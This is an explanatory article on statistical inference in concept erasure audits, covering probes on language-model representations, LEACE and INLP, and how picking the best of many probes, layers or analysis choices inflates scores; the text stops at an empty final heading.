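# Choosing the best of many probes: statistical inference in concept erasure audits

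## Probes, concept erasure and the claims an audit makes

Concept erasure edits the internal representations of a neural network so that a chosen attribute, such as a person's gender or race, can no longer be predicted from them. Researchers use it for fairness, such as to stop a recruitment system from acting on an applicant's gender, and for interpretability, where they remove a concept from a network and observe how its behaviour changes. Both uses require checking that the concept is gone, usually through an audit with probes, which are small classifiers that try to predict the attribute from the edited representations. Auditors usually train many probes, because a network has many layers and a probe can take many forms. This search creates two statistical problems. The best of many scores is inflated, and a claim that the concept is gone has to hold against the strongest probe.

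### From a biography to a probe

Much of the research on erasure uses one dataset, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). It contains 397,340 short English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each is labelled with one of 28 occupations and a binary gender inferred from the pronouns. The researchers removed the opening sentence, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. In their invented example, a nurse's biography, the remaining text mentions her degree and her experience with weight loss surgery and patient support.

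One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Deleting first names and pronouns did not remove all the information about gender. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a classifier given only which words occurred still predicted gender correctly 65.5% of the time, and a recurrent neural network did so 68.2% of the time. Words such as "husband" and "mother" were still in the text, and so many words correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible. Concept erasure keeps the text unchanged and instead edits what a network computes from it.

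A language model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from those of the layer before. The vector at a given layer is the model's representation of the text at that layer. The base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers, and each vector holds 768 numbers. To represent a whole biography, researchers usually take BERT's last-layer vector for a marker at the start of every text. With newer models, they often average the vectors for all the words. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) does this for GPT-2, DeepSeek and LLaMA. Nancy Lee's biography is now a list of numbers with the label "female".

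A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from such vectors while the model's weights stay fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "female" if the total exceeds a threshold. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) first passes the vector through one or more layers of nonlinear hidden units, which lets it pick up patterns that no weighted sum can express.

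The auditor has to choose among these forms, and then choose the hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared linear probes with MLPs of one and two hidden layers. They varied the number of hidden units, the strength of two kinds of regularisation, the amount of training data and the length of training, and remarked that the field had little consensus on how to design a probe. The auditor also has to choose which layer to probe. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on grammatical categories, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer of one model and 96.6% on the second.

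An auditor fits the probe's weights on the training data, compares settings on the validation data, and uses the test data to estimate how well the finished probe does on new examples. The test data should play no part in the first two steps. De-Arteaga and colleagues used 65% of their biographies for training, 10% for validation and 25%, or 99,335 biographies, for testing.

### Erasing a concept with linear methods

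An eraser is a function r that replaces each representation x with an edited one, r(x). It has to make the concept impossible to predict from r(x) while changing everything else as little as possible. For example, after gender is erased from the biography vectors, they should still predict occupation.

Whether a concept is unpredictable depends on the kind of classifier, because one kind may find what another misses. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore defined protection relative to a class of classifiers. The data guard a concept against a class if no classifier in it does better than always guessing the most common label. Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess.

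Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) made this exact in *LEACE*. They measured a predictor by its expected loss, the average penalty for its errors, under any penalty that is a convex function of the prediction. They proved that, under this definition, a representation linearly guards a concept if and only if every class has the same mean vector. For gender, the average vector of the women's biographies must equal that of the men's. Equivalently, every coordinate of the representation must have zero covariance with the label.

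If the women and the men have the same mean vector, no linear predictor does better than a constant under a convex loss. A linear predictor's average output for each group depends only on that group's mean vector, so the average output is the same for both groups. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every output with that average cannot increase the average loss. If the means differ, a predictor with a small slope along the difference between them has a lower cross-entropy loss, the loss that logistic regression minimises, than any constant.

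LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal with a single formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here x is one representation and μ is the mean of all of them. W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the representations' covariance matrix (a pseudoinverse where no true inverse exists). Multiplying by W makes the data vary equally in all directions. P is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened data covary with the concept label; a concept with two values has only one such direction. W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, undoes the whitening. So the formula centres and whitens x, isolates the part that covaries with the concept, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from x.

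In the simplest case, the coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance, and men and women differ on average only in the first. LEACE then sets everyone's first coordinate to its overall mean and changes nothing else. Belrose and colleagues proved that, among all maps that multiply by a matrix, add a constant and achieve linear guardedness, LEACE moves the data least in mean squared distance. After LEACE was applied to BERT vectors of the biographies, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of occupation prediction fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

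Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, which removes the directions the classifier used. It repeats this with a new classifier on the projected vectors until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

INLP can remove more than it needs to. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) proved in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that, for linear regression, INLP does not generally find the smallest set of directions to remove. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and classifiers could still beat the majority guess, whereas LEACE removed 17.

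### Why a nonlinear probe may still succeed

Linear erasure gives two groups the same mean, but their distributions can still differ in other ways. For example, the men's vectors might cluster around a point while the women's are spread in a ring around it. The means coincide, so the concept is linearly guarded, but a probe that can compute the distance from the centre separates the groups perfectly.

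After linear erasure, nonlinear probes can predict gender from language-model representations much better than linear probes can. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained MLP probes on BERT vectors of the biographies. The probes predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy before erasure and 98.6% after LEACE removed one of the 768 dimensions. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5%. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap on word vectors after INLP. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) found that MLPs could also recover gender after linear erasure in four other language models. These results are consistent with the theorem about LEACE, which covers only linear predictors.

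Newer erasers aim to make the representation and the concept fully statistically independent, which would defeat every kind of probe. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a network to minimise a measure of dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only when the two are independent. Simai and colleagues pursue the same goal with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. They prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence would together suffice, but acknowledge that training on finite data may not achieve either. The evidence for nonlinear erasure therefore still comes largely from probes. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that a general guarantee against nonlinear probes is impossible without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, a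 representation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

### Accuracy, AUROC and chance

The simplest score for a probe is its accuracy, the share of test examples it labels correctly. Chance level is the score a probe could get without any information from the representation. For accuracy, this is the share of the most common label. It is 50% if the test set has equal numbers of men and women, but 53.7% in the version of the biographies that Simai and colleagues used, where most subjects are men. An accuracy of 54% is therefore 4 percentage points above chance in the first case but only 0.3 points above it in the second.

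A second measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), avoids this dependence on the mix of labels. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a probe for "female" gives two women the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two men 0.6 and 0.2. The woman scores higher in three of the four woman–man pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score independent of the label has an expected AUROC of 0.5, whatever the class proportions.

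Linear guardedness concerns expected loss, so it does not determine a probe's accuracy or AUROC. Suppose a representation is a single number that is 0 for every man, −1 for nine in ten women and 9 for the remaining women. Both groups average 0, so the concept is linearly guarded. Yet the rule "female if below −0.5" is right for 95% of a balanced sample, and ranking people by the same number gives an AUROC of 0.90. Ordinary training would not find that rule. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a logistic-regression probe fully optimised on the data used to fit LEACE gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC on those data is exactly 0.5. Finding chance performance with a linear probe trained on those data therefore only confirms what the algebra already guarantees. On new data the class means will differ a little, and the guarantee no longer applies automatically.

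Any score from a finite test set also carries sampling error. If a probe has probability θ of being right on each of n independent test examples, its observed accuracy has a standard error of √(θ(1 − θ)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many examples. When θ is near one half, the standard error is about √(0.25/n), or 0.025 for n = 400. A probe whose predictions are unrelated to the labels will get about 200 of 400 balanced examples right, and in roughly 95% of test sets it will get 180 to 220 right, an accuracy of 45% to 55%.

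Whether a score differs from chance is a separate question from whether the difference matters. Simai and colleagues describe a gender accuracy of around 56% as approximately random chance, against a majority share of 53.7%. That gap of 2.3 points would be smaller than one standard error on a test set of 400 examples. On a test set the size of the one in the original *Bias in Bios*, which has 99,335 examples, the standard error would be about 0.16 points and the gap would be very unlikely to be noise. The leak may still be small enough to call negligible, but that is a judgement about its consequences, which the test set doesn't measure.

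### Two claims and 1,280 candidates

An audit can support two kinds of claim. A presence claim is that at least one probe can predict the concept better than chance. An absence claim is that no probe in a stated class beats chance at predicting it by more than a stated margin. A single probe from that class that exceeds the margin is enough to establish the presence claim and refute the absence claim, however many other probes fail.

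A claim that a concept is absent has to specify the class of probes, because the claim can be true for one class and false for another. After LEACE, "no linear probe can predict gender from these vectors" and "an MLP can predict gender from these vectors" are both defensible claims about the same BERT representations. The population matters too. Gender may be unpredictable over all the biographies and still predictable among the nurses alone, as Ravfogel and colleagues warned when they introduced INLP. He and colleagues have since proved that this conflict is sometimes unavoidable. When a binary attribute is associated with the binary label that the representation is meant to predict, no representation that keeps a linear signal for the label can prevent linear probes from predicting the attribute both overall and within each group that shares the label.

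In a hypothetical audit, an eraser has edited the representations at all 32 layers of a language model to remove gender. The auditor tries four families of probe at each layer: logistic regression, a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel, and MLPs with one and two hidden layers. Each family has 10 hyperparameter settings, and each combination is run with one random seed, which gives 32 × 4 × 10 = 1,280 candidate probes. The auditor trains every probe on the same set of biographies and scores it on the same 400 others, half of them about women, so chance performance is 0.5.

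Each candidate k, from 1 to 1,280, has a true accuracy and an observed accuracy. The true accuracy θₖ is the share of fresh biographies from the same population that the probe would label correctly with its weights as trained. It is fixed but unknown. (A new seed would produce different weights, and so a different candidate with its own θ.) The observed accuracy θ̂ₖ is the share of the 400 biographies that the probe labelled correctly. A candidate that gets 214 right has θ̂ₖ = 0.535. If the auditor had picked that candidate before looking at any scores, the standard error of 0.025 would describe how far θ̂ₖ is likely to be from θₖ.

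In this notation, the presence claim for the 1,280 candidates is that θₖ > 0.5 for at least one k. The absence claim, with a margin of 0.05 for example, is that θₖ ≤ 0.55 for every k. If the auditor makes the absence claim about a wider class, such as all MLPs with up to two hidden layers, the same bound must hold for every probe in that class. Both claims are about the true accuracies, but the auditor has only the observed ones, and the candidate with the highest θ̂ₖ may not have the highest θₖ.

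## How picking the best of many probes inflates its score

Suppose the eraser in the hypothetical audit worked perfectly. Each of the 1,280 probes then has a true accuracy θₖ of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing. The highest observed accuracy will still be above 50%, because some probes score above their true accuracy by chance and the auditor picks the highest score. The size of the excess depends on how many probes the auditor tries, how many examples are in the test set, and how often the probes make the same mistakes.

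### The best score when every probe is guessing

The score zₖ is the number of standard errors by which a guessing probe's accuracy exceeds chance. It equals the accuracy minus 0.5, divided by 0.025 (the standard error for 400 examples). With this many examples, zₖ very nearly follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Assume for now that the scores of the K probes are independent. The highest score is below a value z only if all K scores are, which has probability Φ(z)ᴷ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a single score is below z. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest score, and averaging over that density gives its expected value:

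E[max zₖ] = ∫ z · K · Φ(z)ᴷ⁻¹ · φ(z) dz

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. For two probes the integral equals 1/√π, or 0.56. For larger searches, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give an approximation that is accurate up to K = 100 million:

E[max zₖ] ≈ (0.2069 ln ln K + 0.942)⁴

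With K = 32, or one probe per layer, the best probe is expected to score 2.07 standard errors above chance. With K = 1,280, it is expected to score 3.31 standard errors above chance. Since the standard error is 0.025, the best probe's expected accuracy is 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.025, or 55.2%, in the smaller search and 58.3% in the larger one. The table gives the figures for searches of different sizes when all the probes are guessing independently.

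| Search | Probes | Expected best score, in standard errors | Winner's accuracy, 400 examples | Winner's accuracy, 4,000 examples | Chance that at least one probe passes a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe, chosen in advance | 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 5% |
| One layer, four families | 4 | 1.03 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 19% |
| 32 layers, one family | 32 | 2.07 | 55.2% | 51.6% | 81% |
| 32 layers, four families | 128 | 2.59 | 56.5% | 52.0% | 99.9% |
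| The full search | 1,280 | 3.31 | 58.3% | 52.6% | almost 100% |

The last column concerns the usual significance test. A guessing probe has a 5% chance of classifying 217 or more of the 400 biographies correctly, so an auditor who tests one probe at the 5% level will treat a score of at least 217 as evidence of a leak. With 32 independent guessing probes, the chance that none reaches 217 is 0.95³², or 19%, so at least one passes the test in the other 81% of audits.

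The highest score also varies less than a single probe's score. A second formula from Balakrishnan and colleagues gives the highest of 1,280 scores a standard deviation of 0.34 standard errors, or 0.9 percentage points. If a second auditor repeated the whole search on 400 new biographies, the new highest score would usually also fall between 57% and 60%. The finding would appear to replicate, even though a different probe had probably scored highest.

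The excess grows slowly with the number of probes. A short argument shows why, and it doesn't need independence. Let Xₖ = θ̂ₖ − θₖ be the error in probe k's observed accuracy, and suppose that for every t > 0 the average of exp(tXₖ) is at most exp(t²σ²/2), as it is for a normal variable with standard deviation σ. By Jensen's inequality, exp(t · E[max Xₖ]) is at most the average of exp(t · max Xₖ). The largest of K positive numbers is at most their sum, so that average is at most K · exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

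E[max Xₖ] ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln K)/σ, which gives

E[max Xₖ] ≤ σ√(2 ln K)

*Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) states this bound for normal variables and notes that they need not be independent. A probe's accuracy on n examples meets the condition with σ = 1/(2√n), whatever its true accuracy, because each answer is either right or wrong. For n = 400, σ is 0.025. The bound is 2.63 standard errors for 32 probes and 3.78 for 1,280, somewhat above the exact values for independent probes. Squaring the number of probes multiplies the bound by only √2. Using four times as many test examples halves σ and therefore the bound.

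### Why similar probes inflate the score less

The probes in a real audit are far from independent. They share their training and test data, so an unusual biography can cause errors in many of them at once.

The simplest way to allow for this is to give every pair of scores the same correlation ρ. Each score is then the sum of a shared part and a separate part:

zₖ = √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · Uₖ

S and all the Uₖ are independent standard normal variables. The variance of zₖ is ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1, and the covariance of any two scores is ρ, as required. S shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect which probe wins, and its mean is zero. The expected maximum is therefore √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent scores. *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to obtain results for equally correlated variables from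 the independent case, and *The Moments of the Maximum of Normally Distributed Dependent Values* (Aksomaitis and Burauskaitė-Harju, 2009) uses the same decomposition.

With ρ = 0.9, the factor is √0.1, or 0.32. The best of 32 guessing probes then has an expected accuracy of 51.6% instead of 55.2%, and the best of 1,280 has 52.6% instead of 58.3%. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the excess as much as making the test set ten times as large would.

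Two probes must be very similar to have a correlation of 0.9. If each is right half the time, and they are both right or both wrong on a fraction a of the biographies, their correlation is 2a − 1, so a correlation of 0.9 requires a to be 95%. Correlations in a real audit also differ from pair to pair. By Slepian's inequality, a standard result about normal variables, if every pair has a correlation of at least ρ, the expected maximum is no higher than it would be if every pair had exactly ρ.

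Probes trained on neighbouring layers are likely to be highly correlated. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. The vector at layer 17 is the vector at layer 16 plus an update, and much of the earlier vector usually remains. Two linear probes trained on these vectors with the same labels will fit many of the same accidental patterns in the training data and mislabel many of the same test biographies. Layers that are far apart have less in common, and so may probes from different families.

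A new random seed can also produce a rather different probe. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of what language models represent about syntax, reports accuracies of 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 for three seeds of one probe on the same layer of Gemma-4 E4B Base. The mean is 0.569, but reporting only the best seed would give 0.625. For another model, Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, all three seeds scored exactly 0.625.

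Similarity of this kind helps explain why machine-learning benchmarks stay reliable despite heavy reuse. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Given their accuracies, that figure would have been 62% if their mistakes were independent. The difference corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6, which would cut the inflation from picking the best by a little over a third. Models from a large random hyperparameter search on another image dataset, which is closer to what an auditor of probes does, were also highly similar. Choosing a layer also inflated scores only slightly, by 0.001 to 0.019 over 12 layers in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) and by at most 0.010 in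 *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026).

Choosing the best of many prompts for a language model raises the same problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that when a search reuses the test items, the winner's score may not match its performance on fresh data. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint covering three text-classification tasks and two small language models, estimates that correlation makes a pool of 105 to 111 prompts behave like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Counts this low are possible, since 32 scores correlated at 0.9 have the same expected excess as between two and three independent scores, and 1,280 have the same as about four.

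The preprint's figures are hard to reconcile. It reports that the best of 100 prompts, scored on 100 examples of one task, had an accuracy 0.088 too high. The standard error of an accuracy on 100 examples is at most 0.05, so this bias is at least 1.76 standard errors. Producing it would take about 16 independent prompts, but the preprint's estimate of the effective number of candidates is 3.5. The preprint also describes correlation as raising the bias above the independent case, when positive correlation lowers it. The estimate of 3.5 is therefore weak evidence. The preprint's finding about corrections fits the theory better. Subtracting the excess expected from independent candidates overcorrected so much that it was worse than no correction.

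### False findings of presence

An auditor who judges the best of many probes as if it had been chosen in advance can conclude that a perfect eraser has failed. If 1,280 probes guess independently, the best of them is expected to score 3.31 standard errors above chance. A probe chosen in advance would score at least that high in only about one in 2,100 audits of a perfect eraser.

Correlation makes false findings less common but doesn't remove them. With 32 probes, the chance that at least one passes the 5% test falls from 81% when they are independent to about 15% when they are correlated at 0.9, which is still three times the nominal rate. The average excess is small in this case, but the shared part of the scores sometimes raises all 32 together, and the best probe then needs only a small further chance increase to pass.

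Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured the effect in cancer research, where analysts often try many classifiers on data from few patients. They used two public datasets of gene activity in tissue samples, one for colon cancer (62 samples, 40 of them cancerous) and one for prostate cancer (102 samples, 52 of them cancerous). They built 124 classifiers from ten standard methods by varying the tuning values, the number of genes and how they chose the genes. They then shuffled the labels 20 times, which destroyed any real relationship between genes and cancer but kept the correlations among the genes. For each shuffle, they estimated every classifier's error rate by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the samples and tests on the remaining fifth.

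The median error rate of the best classifier was 31% on the colon data and 41% on the prostate data, although there was nothing to learn. The medians over all classifiers and shuffles were 43% and 52%. The colon result is less dramatic than it looks, because always guessing "tumour" would be wrong only 35% of the time. The best classifier beat that baseline by 4 or 5 percentage points. On the prostate data, it beat a baseline of 49% by 8 points.

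The best classifier on the prostate data had an error rate 9 points below 50%, which is about 1.8 standard errors for 102 samples. The best of 124 independent guessers would be about 2.6 standard errors better than chance. Correlated classifiers would produce this smaller gap, though the comparison is rough because cross-validated error rates do not have exactly this standard error.

A small part of the search produced much of the optimism. When Boulesteix and Strobl fixed the number of genes and the way of choosing them, and varied only the classification method and a few tuning values, the median error of the best classifier was already 34% on the colon data and 46% on the prostate data. Varying the remaining choices as well lowered it to 31% and 41%. An auditor who tries a few quite different families of probe may therefore produce much of the inflation that a far larger grid would.

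The same study shows that selection can hide the effect of having less data. With the true labels restored, the researchers drew random subsamples containing 60% to 95% of the patients. Individual classifiers should do worse with fewer patients, but the median error of the best classifier stayed at about 12% to 13% on the colon data and 5% to 6% on the prostate data. Smaller samples made the 124 error rates noisier, so picking the lowest one understated the error by more, which roughly offset the loss in real performance.

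### Deeper models get more chances

The inflation also distorts comparisons between models, because a deeper model gives the auditor more layers to search. If each layer has one probe that guesses independently of the others, the best probe's expected accuracy is 55.2% in a model with 32 layers and 56.1% in a model with 80. The deeper model would seem to leak more, even though both erasures were perfect.

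Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found this effect in research on whether different neural networks represent the world alike. The hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow, even between image models and text models. To test it, researchers often compute a similarity score for every pair of layers in two models and report the highest. If each model has 32 layers, they are reporting the highest of 1,024 scores.

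Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used score, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely the similarities between inputs in one representation match those in another. Gröger and colleagues generated pairs of artificial "models" whose layers contained independent random numbers, so no two layers were related. As they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, the highest CKA score rose. Correcting each pair of layers for chance before taking the maximum did not remove the inflation. Shuffling the inputs and recomputing the maximum over all pairs did, and shuffled-label thresholds for probes use the same idea.

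They then reanalysed 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. Before correction, the highest CKA score correlated at 0.86 with the language model's performance, which looked like convergence. After correction, the correlation fell to 0.45. The correction also removed an effect of width, since CKA is higher by chance when vectors are long relative to the number of inputs, so depth may account for only part of this fall. Some evidence for convergence remained, because a measure based only on whether two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours still had a correlation of about 0.85 after correction.

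### Real leaks look larger than they are

Selection also exaggerates real leaks. Suppose all 32 layers leak gender slightly, so that every probe has a true accuracy of 55%, and their scores are independent. The highest score on 400 biographies is then 60.1% on average. An auditor who reports that score is right that there is a leak but overstates its size, at about 10 points above chance instead of 5.

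Economists and statisticians call this the winner's curse. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) explain it in *Inference on Winners* with a trial of several policies. Each policy's estimated effect is unbiased if the researcher picks the policy in advance. But a policy is more likely to come first when the trial has overestimated its effect, so follow-up trials of the winner tend to find a smaller one. When they reanalysed an experiment on charitable giving, their corrected estimate for the best-performing incentive was below the lower end of the conventional confidence interval.

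For a set of probes, the selection optimism has two sources. Let w be the winning probe and θ_max the true accuracy of the strongest probe. Then

E[θ̂_w − θ_w] = (E[θ̂_w] − θ_max) + (θ_max − E[θ_w])

The first bracket is how far the winner's observed score overshoots the accuracy of the strongest probe. The second is the accuracy lost because the winner may be a weaker probe that scored well by chance. Neither can be negative. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) proved that the overshoot is at most what it would be if all the candidates were equally good and had the same errors. The same limit applies to the total, because the winner's error cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates. They also proved that the overshoot shrinks to zero as the test set grows.

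The upward bias is therefore largest when the candidates have similar true accuracies. If one probe has a true accuracy of 65% and the other 31 are at chance, one of those 31 will almost never score highest, and the winner's score is nearly unbiased. In simulations with 2, 10 and 50 policies, Andrews and colleagues likewise found that the bias was largest when the policies were equally effective and shrank as one became clearly better than the rest.

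Picking the best probe also makes its confidence interval unreliable. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so it misses the winner's true accuracy whenever chance has raised the winner's score by more than that. For a single probe, this happens 2.5% of the time. With 32 equally good and independent probes, the winner's interval contains its true accuracy only 44% of the time (0.975³²), and with 1,280 it almost never does.

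### The best layer may not be the best

Auditors often want to know where a leak is as well as how large it is. They may report that gender is most predictable at layer 17, and an interpretability researcher may then look for an explanation there. If all 32 layers have the same true accuracy and their scores are equally correlated, each layer is equally likely to score highest, so the same layer would come first on new data only about 3% of the time.

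High correlation between layers' scores makes the winner's score more trustworthy, but the winner may still not be the best layer. When the auditor compares two layers, the shared part of their scores cancels, and the rest decides the winner. Correlation does help when the layers' true accuracies differ enough. Suppose one layer has a true accuracy of 61% and another 60%. On 400 examples, the weaker layer would score higher about 39% of the time if the scores were independent, and about 18% of the time if their correlation were 0.9. But neighbouring layers often differ by much less than a percentage point. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which measures probe performance by a partial correlation, the top three layers differed by less than 0.015 in every model tested, and by only 0.0006 in Mistral 7B.

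Leaderboards of language models have the same problem. *The Leaderboard Lottery* used data calibrated to a public leaderboard and resampled the test prompts. The top-ranked model was truly the best in only 0% to 58% of cases, depending on the task. The sets of models that could plausibly be the best, at 95% confidence, contained 8 to 35 models.

The choice of layers can change even when the data stay the same. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that uses a probe on four automatically selected layers to stop a language model's reasoning once it has done enough to answer. In ten runs on the same data split, the selected layers overlapped little and the layer rankings were almost uncorrelated, but the AUROC hardly changed. The researchers suggest that several combinations of layers carry much the same information, because each layer passes on part of what came before. They caution against assuming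 that the selected layers matter most to the model's computation. In an erasure audit, an engineer who fixes only the highest-scoring layer may leave the concept equally detectable in nearby layers.

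## Analysis choices that widen the search without being counted

The figures for the best of 1,280 probes depend on knowing how many probes were compared. But an auditor also decides which word's vector to use, how to label the biographies, which metric to report and when to stop. These decisions widen the search if the data influence them, even when the auditor trains one probe and runs one test.

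### One test out of many possible tests

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish four ways of arriving at a significance test. A researcher may have only one test available, or may commit in advance to one of several. A researcher may also run many tests and report the best, as an auditor does when picking the highest of 1,280 scores. Their paper is about the fourth, less obvious case, in which the researcher runs one test but would have run a different one if the data had been different. They write the result as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ stands for the analysis choices, which here depend on y.

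The single test is invalid because its p-value depends on how the researcher would have analyzed other datasets. A p-value is the probability, if there is no effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and that probability is calculated over the datasets that could have arisen.

For example, an auditor plots the erased vectors of the 400 test biographies at two token positions. Men and women look slightly better separated at one of them, so the auditor trains and tests a probe only there. If the erasure was perfect and the plot shows which of two independent probes would score higher, the chosen probe passes a 5% test in 9.75% of audits (1 − 0.95²), even though the auditor can truthfully report only one test. If the auditor instead chose from plots of 32 layers, the rate would again be 81%, the same as if the auditor had tested every layer.

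Gelman and Loken's examples include two psychology studies of the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in 2013. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 with all other days and reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Durante and colleagues, who studied voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and reported opposite effects in single and married women. Beall and Tracy replied to criticism that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. This is also true of "The erased model still represents gender", since a successful probe at any layer or position would support it.

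Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who uses p-values has to accept criticism for tests they never ran, even if it seems unfair. They find it implausible that an analysis would have been the same whatever the data unless the plan was written in advance, partly because similar studies make different choices. They also say that the problem would be minor with large effects, large samples and little noise. Forking paths could easily produce an accuracy of 57%, but not the near-perfect accuracy of the MLP probes after LEACE.

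Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, adds that choices about how to prepare the data count as much as choices about which comparison to make. An auditor who drops some biographies after seeing the scores widens the search, just as switching layers would.

### Counting the choices in an erasure audit

The 1,280 candidates differ in layer, probe family and hyperparameters, including regularisation strength. The table lists further choices and how each could help an auditor reach the verdict they hope for.

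| Choice | Typical options | To find a leak | To find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | Opening marker, last word, average of all words | Report the position with the highest score | Probe only the position used to fit the eraser |
| Seed | Five random starts | Report the best | Report one poor run |
| Label definition | Gender from pronouns or from first names | Keep the labels that probes predict best | Keep noisy labels that no probe predicts well |
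| Class balance | Original shares or equal numbers | Compare accuracy on unequal classes with 50% | Balance the classes by discarding data, leaving too few examples to detect a leak |
| Metric | Accuracy or AUROC | Report whichever is further above chance | Report accuracy for a rare attribute, where always guessing "no" is hard to beat |
| Score orientation | AUROC as it stands, or the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC | Reverse every score below 0.5 | Average scores above and below 0.5 |
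| Erasure steps | Any number of rounds | Audit an early round | Stop at the first round that passes |
| End of the search | Any time | Continue until a probe succeeds | Stop while every probe is failing |

Three positions, five seeds and two metrics increase the number of candidates from 1,280 to 38,400. If all the candidates were independent and performed at chance, the best would be expected to score 4.18 standard errors above chance instead of 3.31, which is an accuracy of 60.4% instead of 58.3%. The true increase would be smaller, because the accuracy and AUROC of the same probe are correlated, as are the scores of similar probes.

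The greater danger is a report that leaves out most of the search. If it mentions only 32 probes, one per layer, a reader will expect the best probe to score about two standard errors above chance when the concept is gone. A score 4.18 standard errors above chance would look like strong evidence of a leak, since 32 probes that were only guessing would produce a score that high less than once in 2,000 audits.

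Reporting the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC can look like a mere convention, but it means choosing the score's orientation after seeing the result. With 200 women and 200 men, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of 0.029. Reporting the larger value raises the expected AUROC from 0.500 to 0.523 and doubles the probe's chance of passing a one-sided 5% test. The extra effect is small in a large search, where the expected best AUROC of 1,280 independent random probes rises only from 0.596 to 0.601. The training labels already determine which of a trained probe's scores should mean "female", so there is usually no reason to reverse them. If a score has no natural direction, such as a vector's position along an axis found without labels, the auditor can fix the direction on the training data.

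Choosing when to stop erasing by testing after each round can make a concept seem absent when it isn't. An engineer who uses INLP may stop at the first round after which a probe fails. Suppose that a nonlinear probe has a true accuracy of 56% after each of ten rounds. On 400 examples, a test at the 5% level would miss this leak about 22% of the time in a round chosen in advance. If the scores in different rounds were independent, the test would miss it in at least one of the ten rounds 92% of the time. The engineer would stop at the first such round and wrongly conclude that it had removed the concept. Correlated scores would make this less likely.

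A similar problem arises when auditors examine parts of a representation separately. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. It averaged the word vectors at each layer and tested each principal component, a direction along which the vectors vary, for correlation with the review's sentiment. Some combinations of layer and component were significant at the 5% level even though the network had never been trained, and any of them could have passed for a discovery if reported alone. The paper deliberately applied no correction for the number of tests, and expects that none of these weak correlations would survive one.

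### The same audit can reach either verdict

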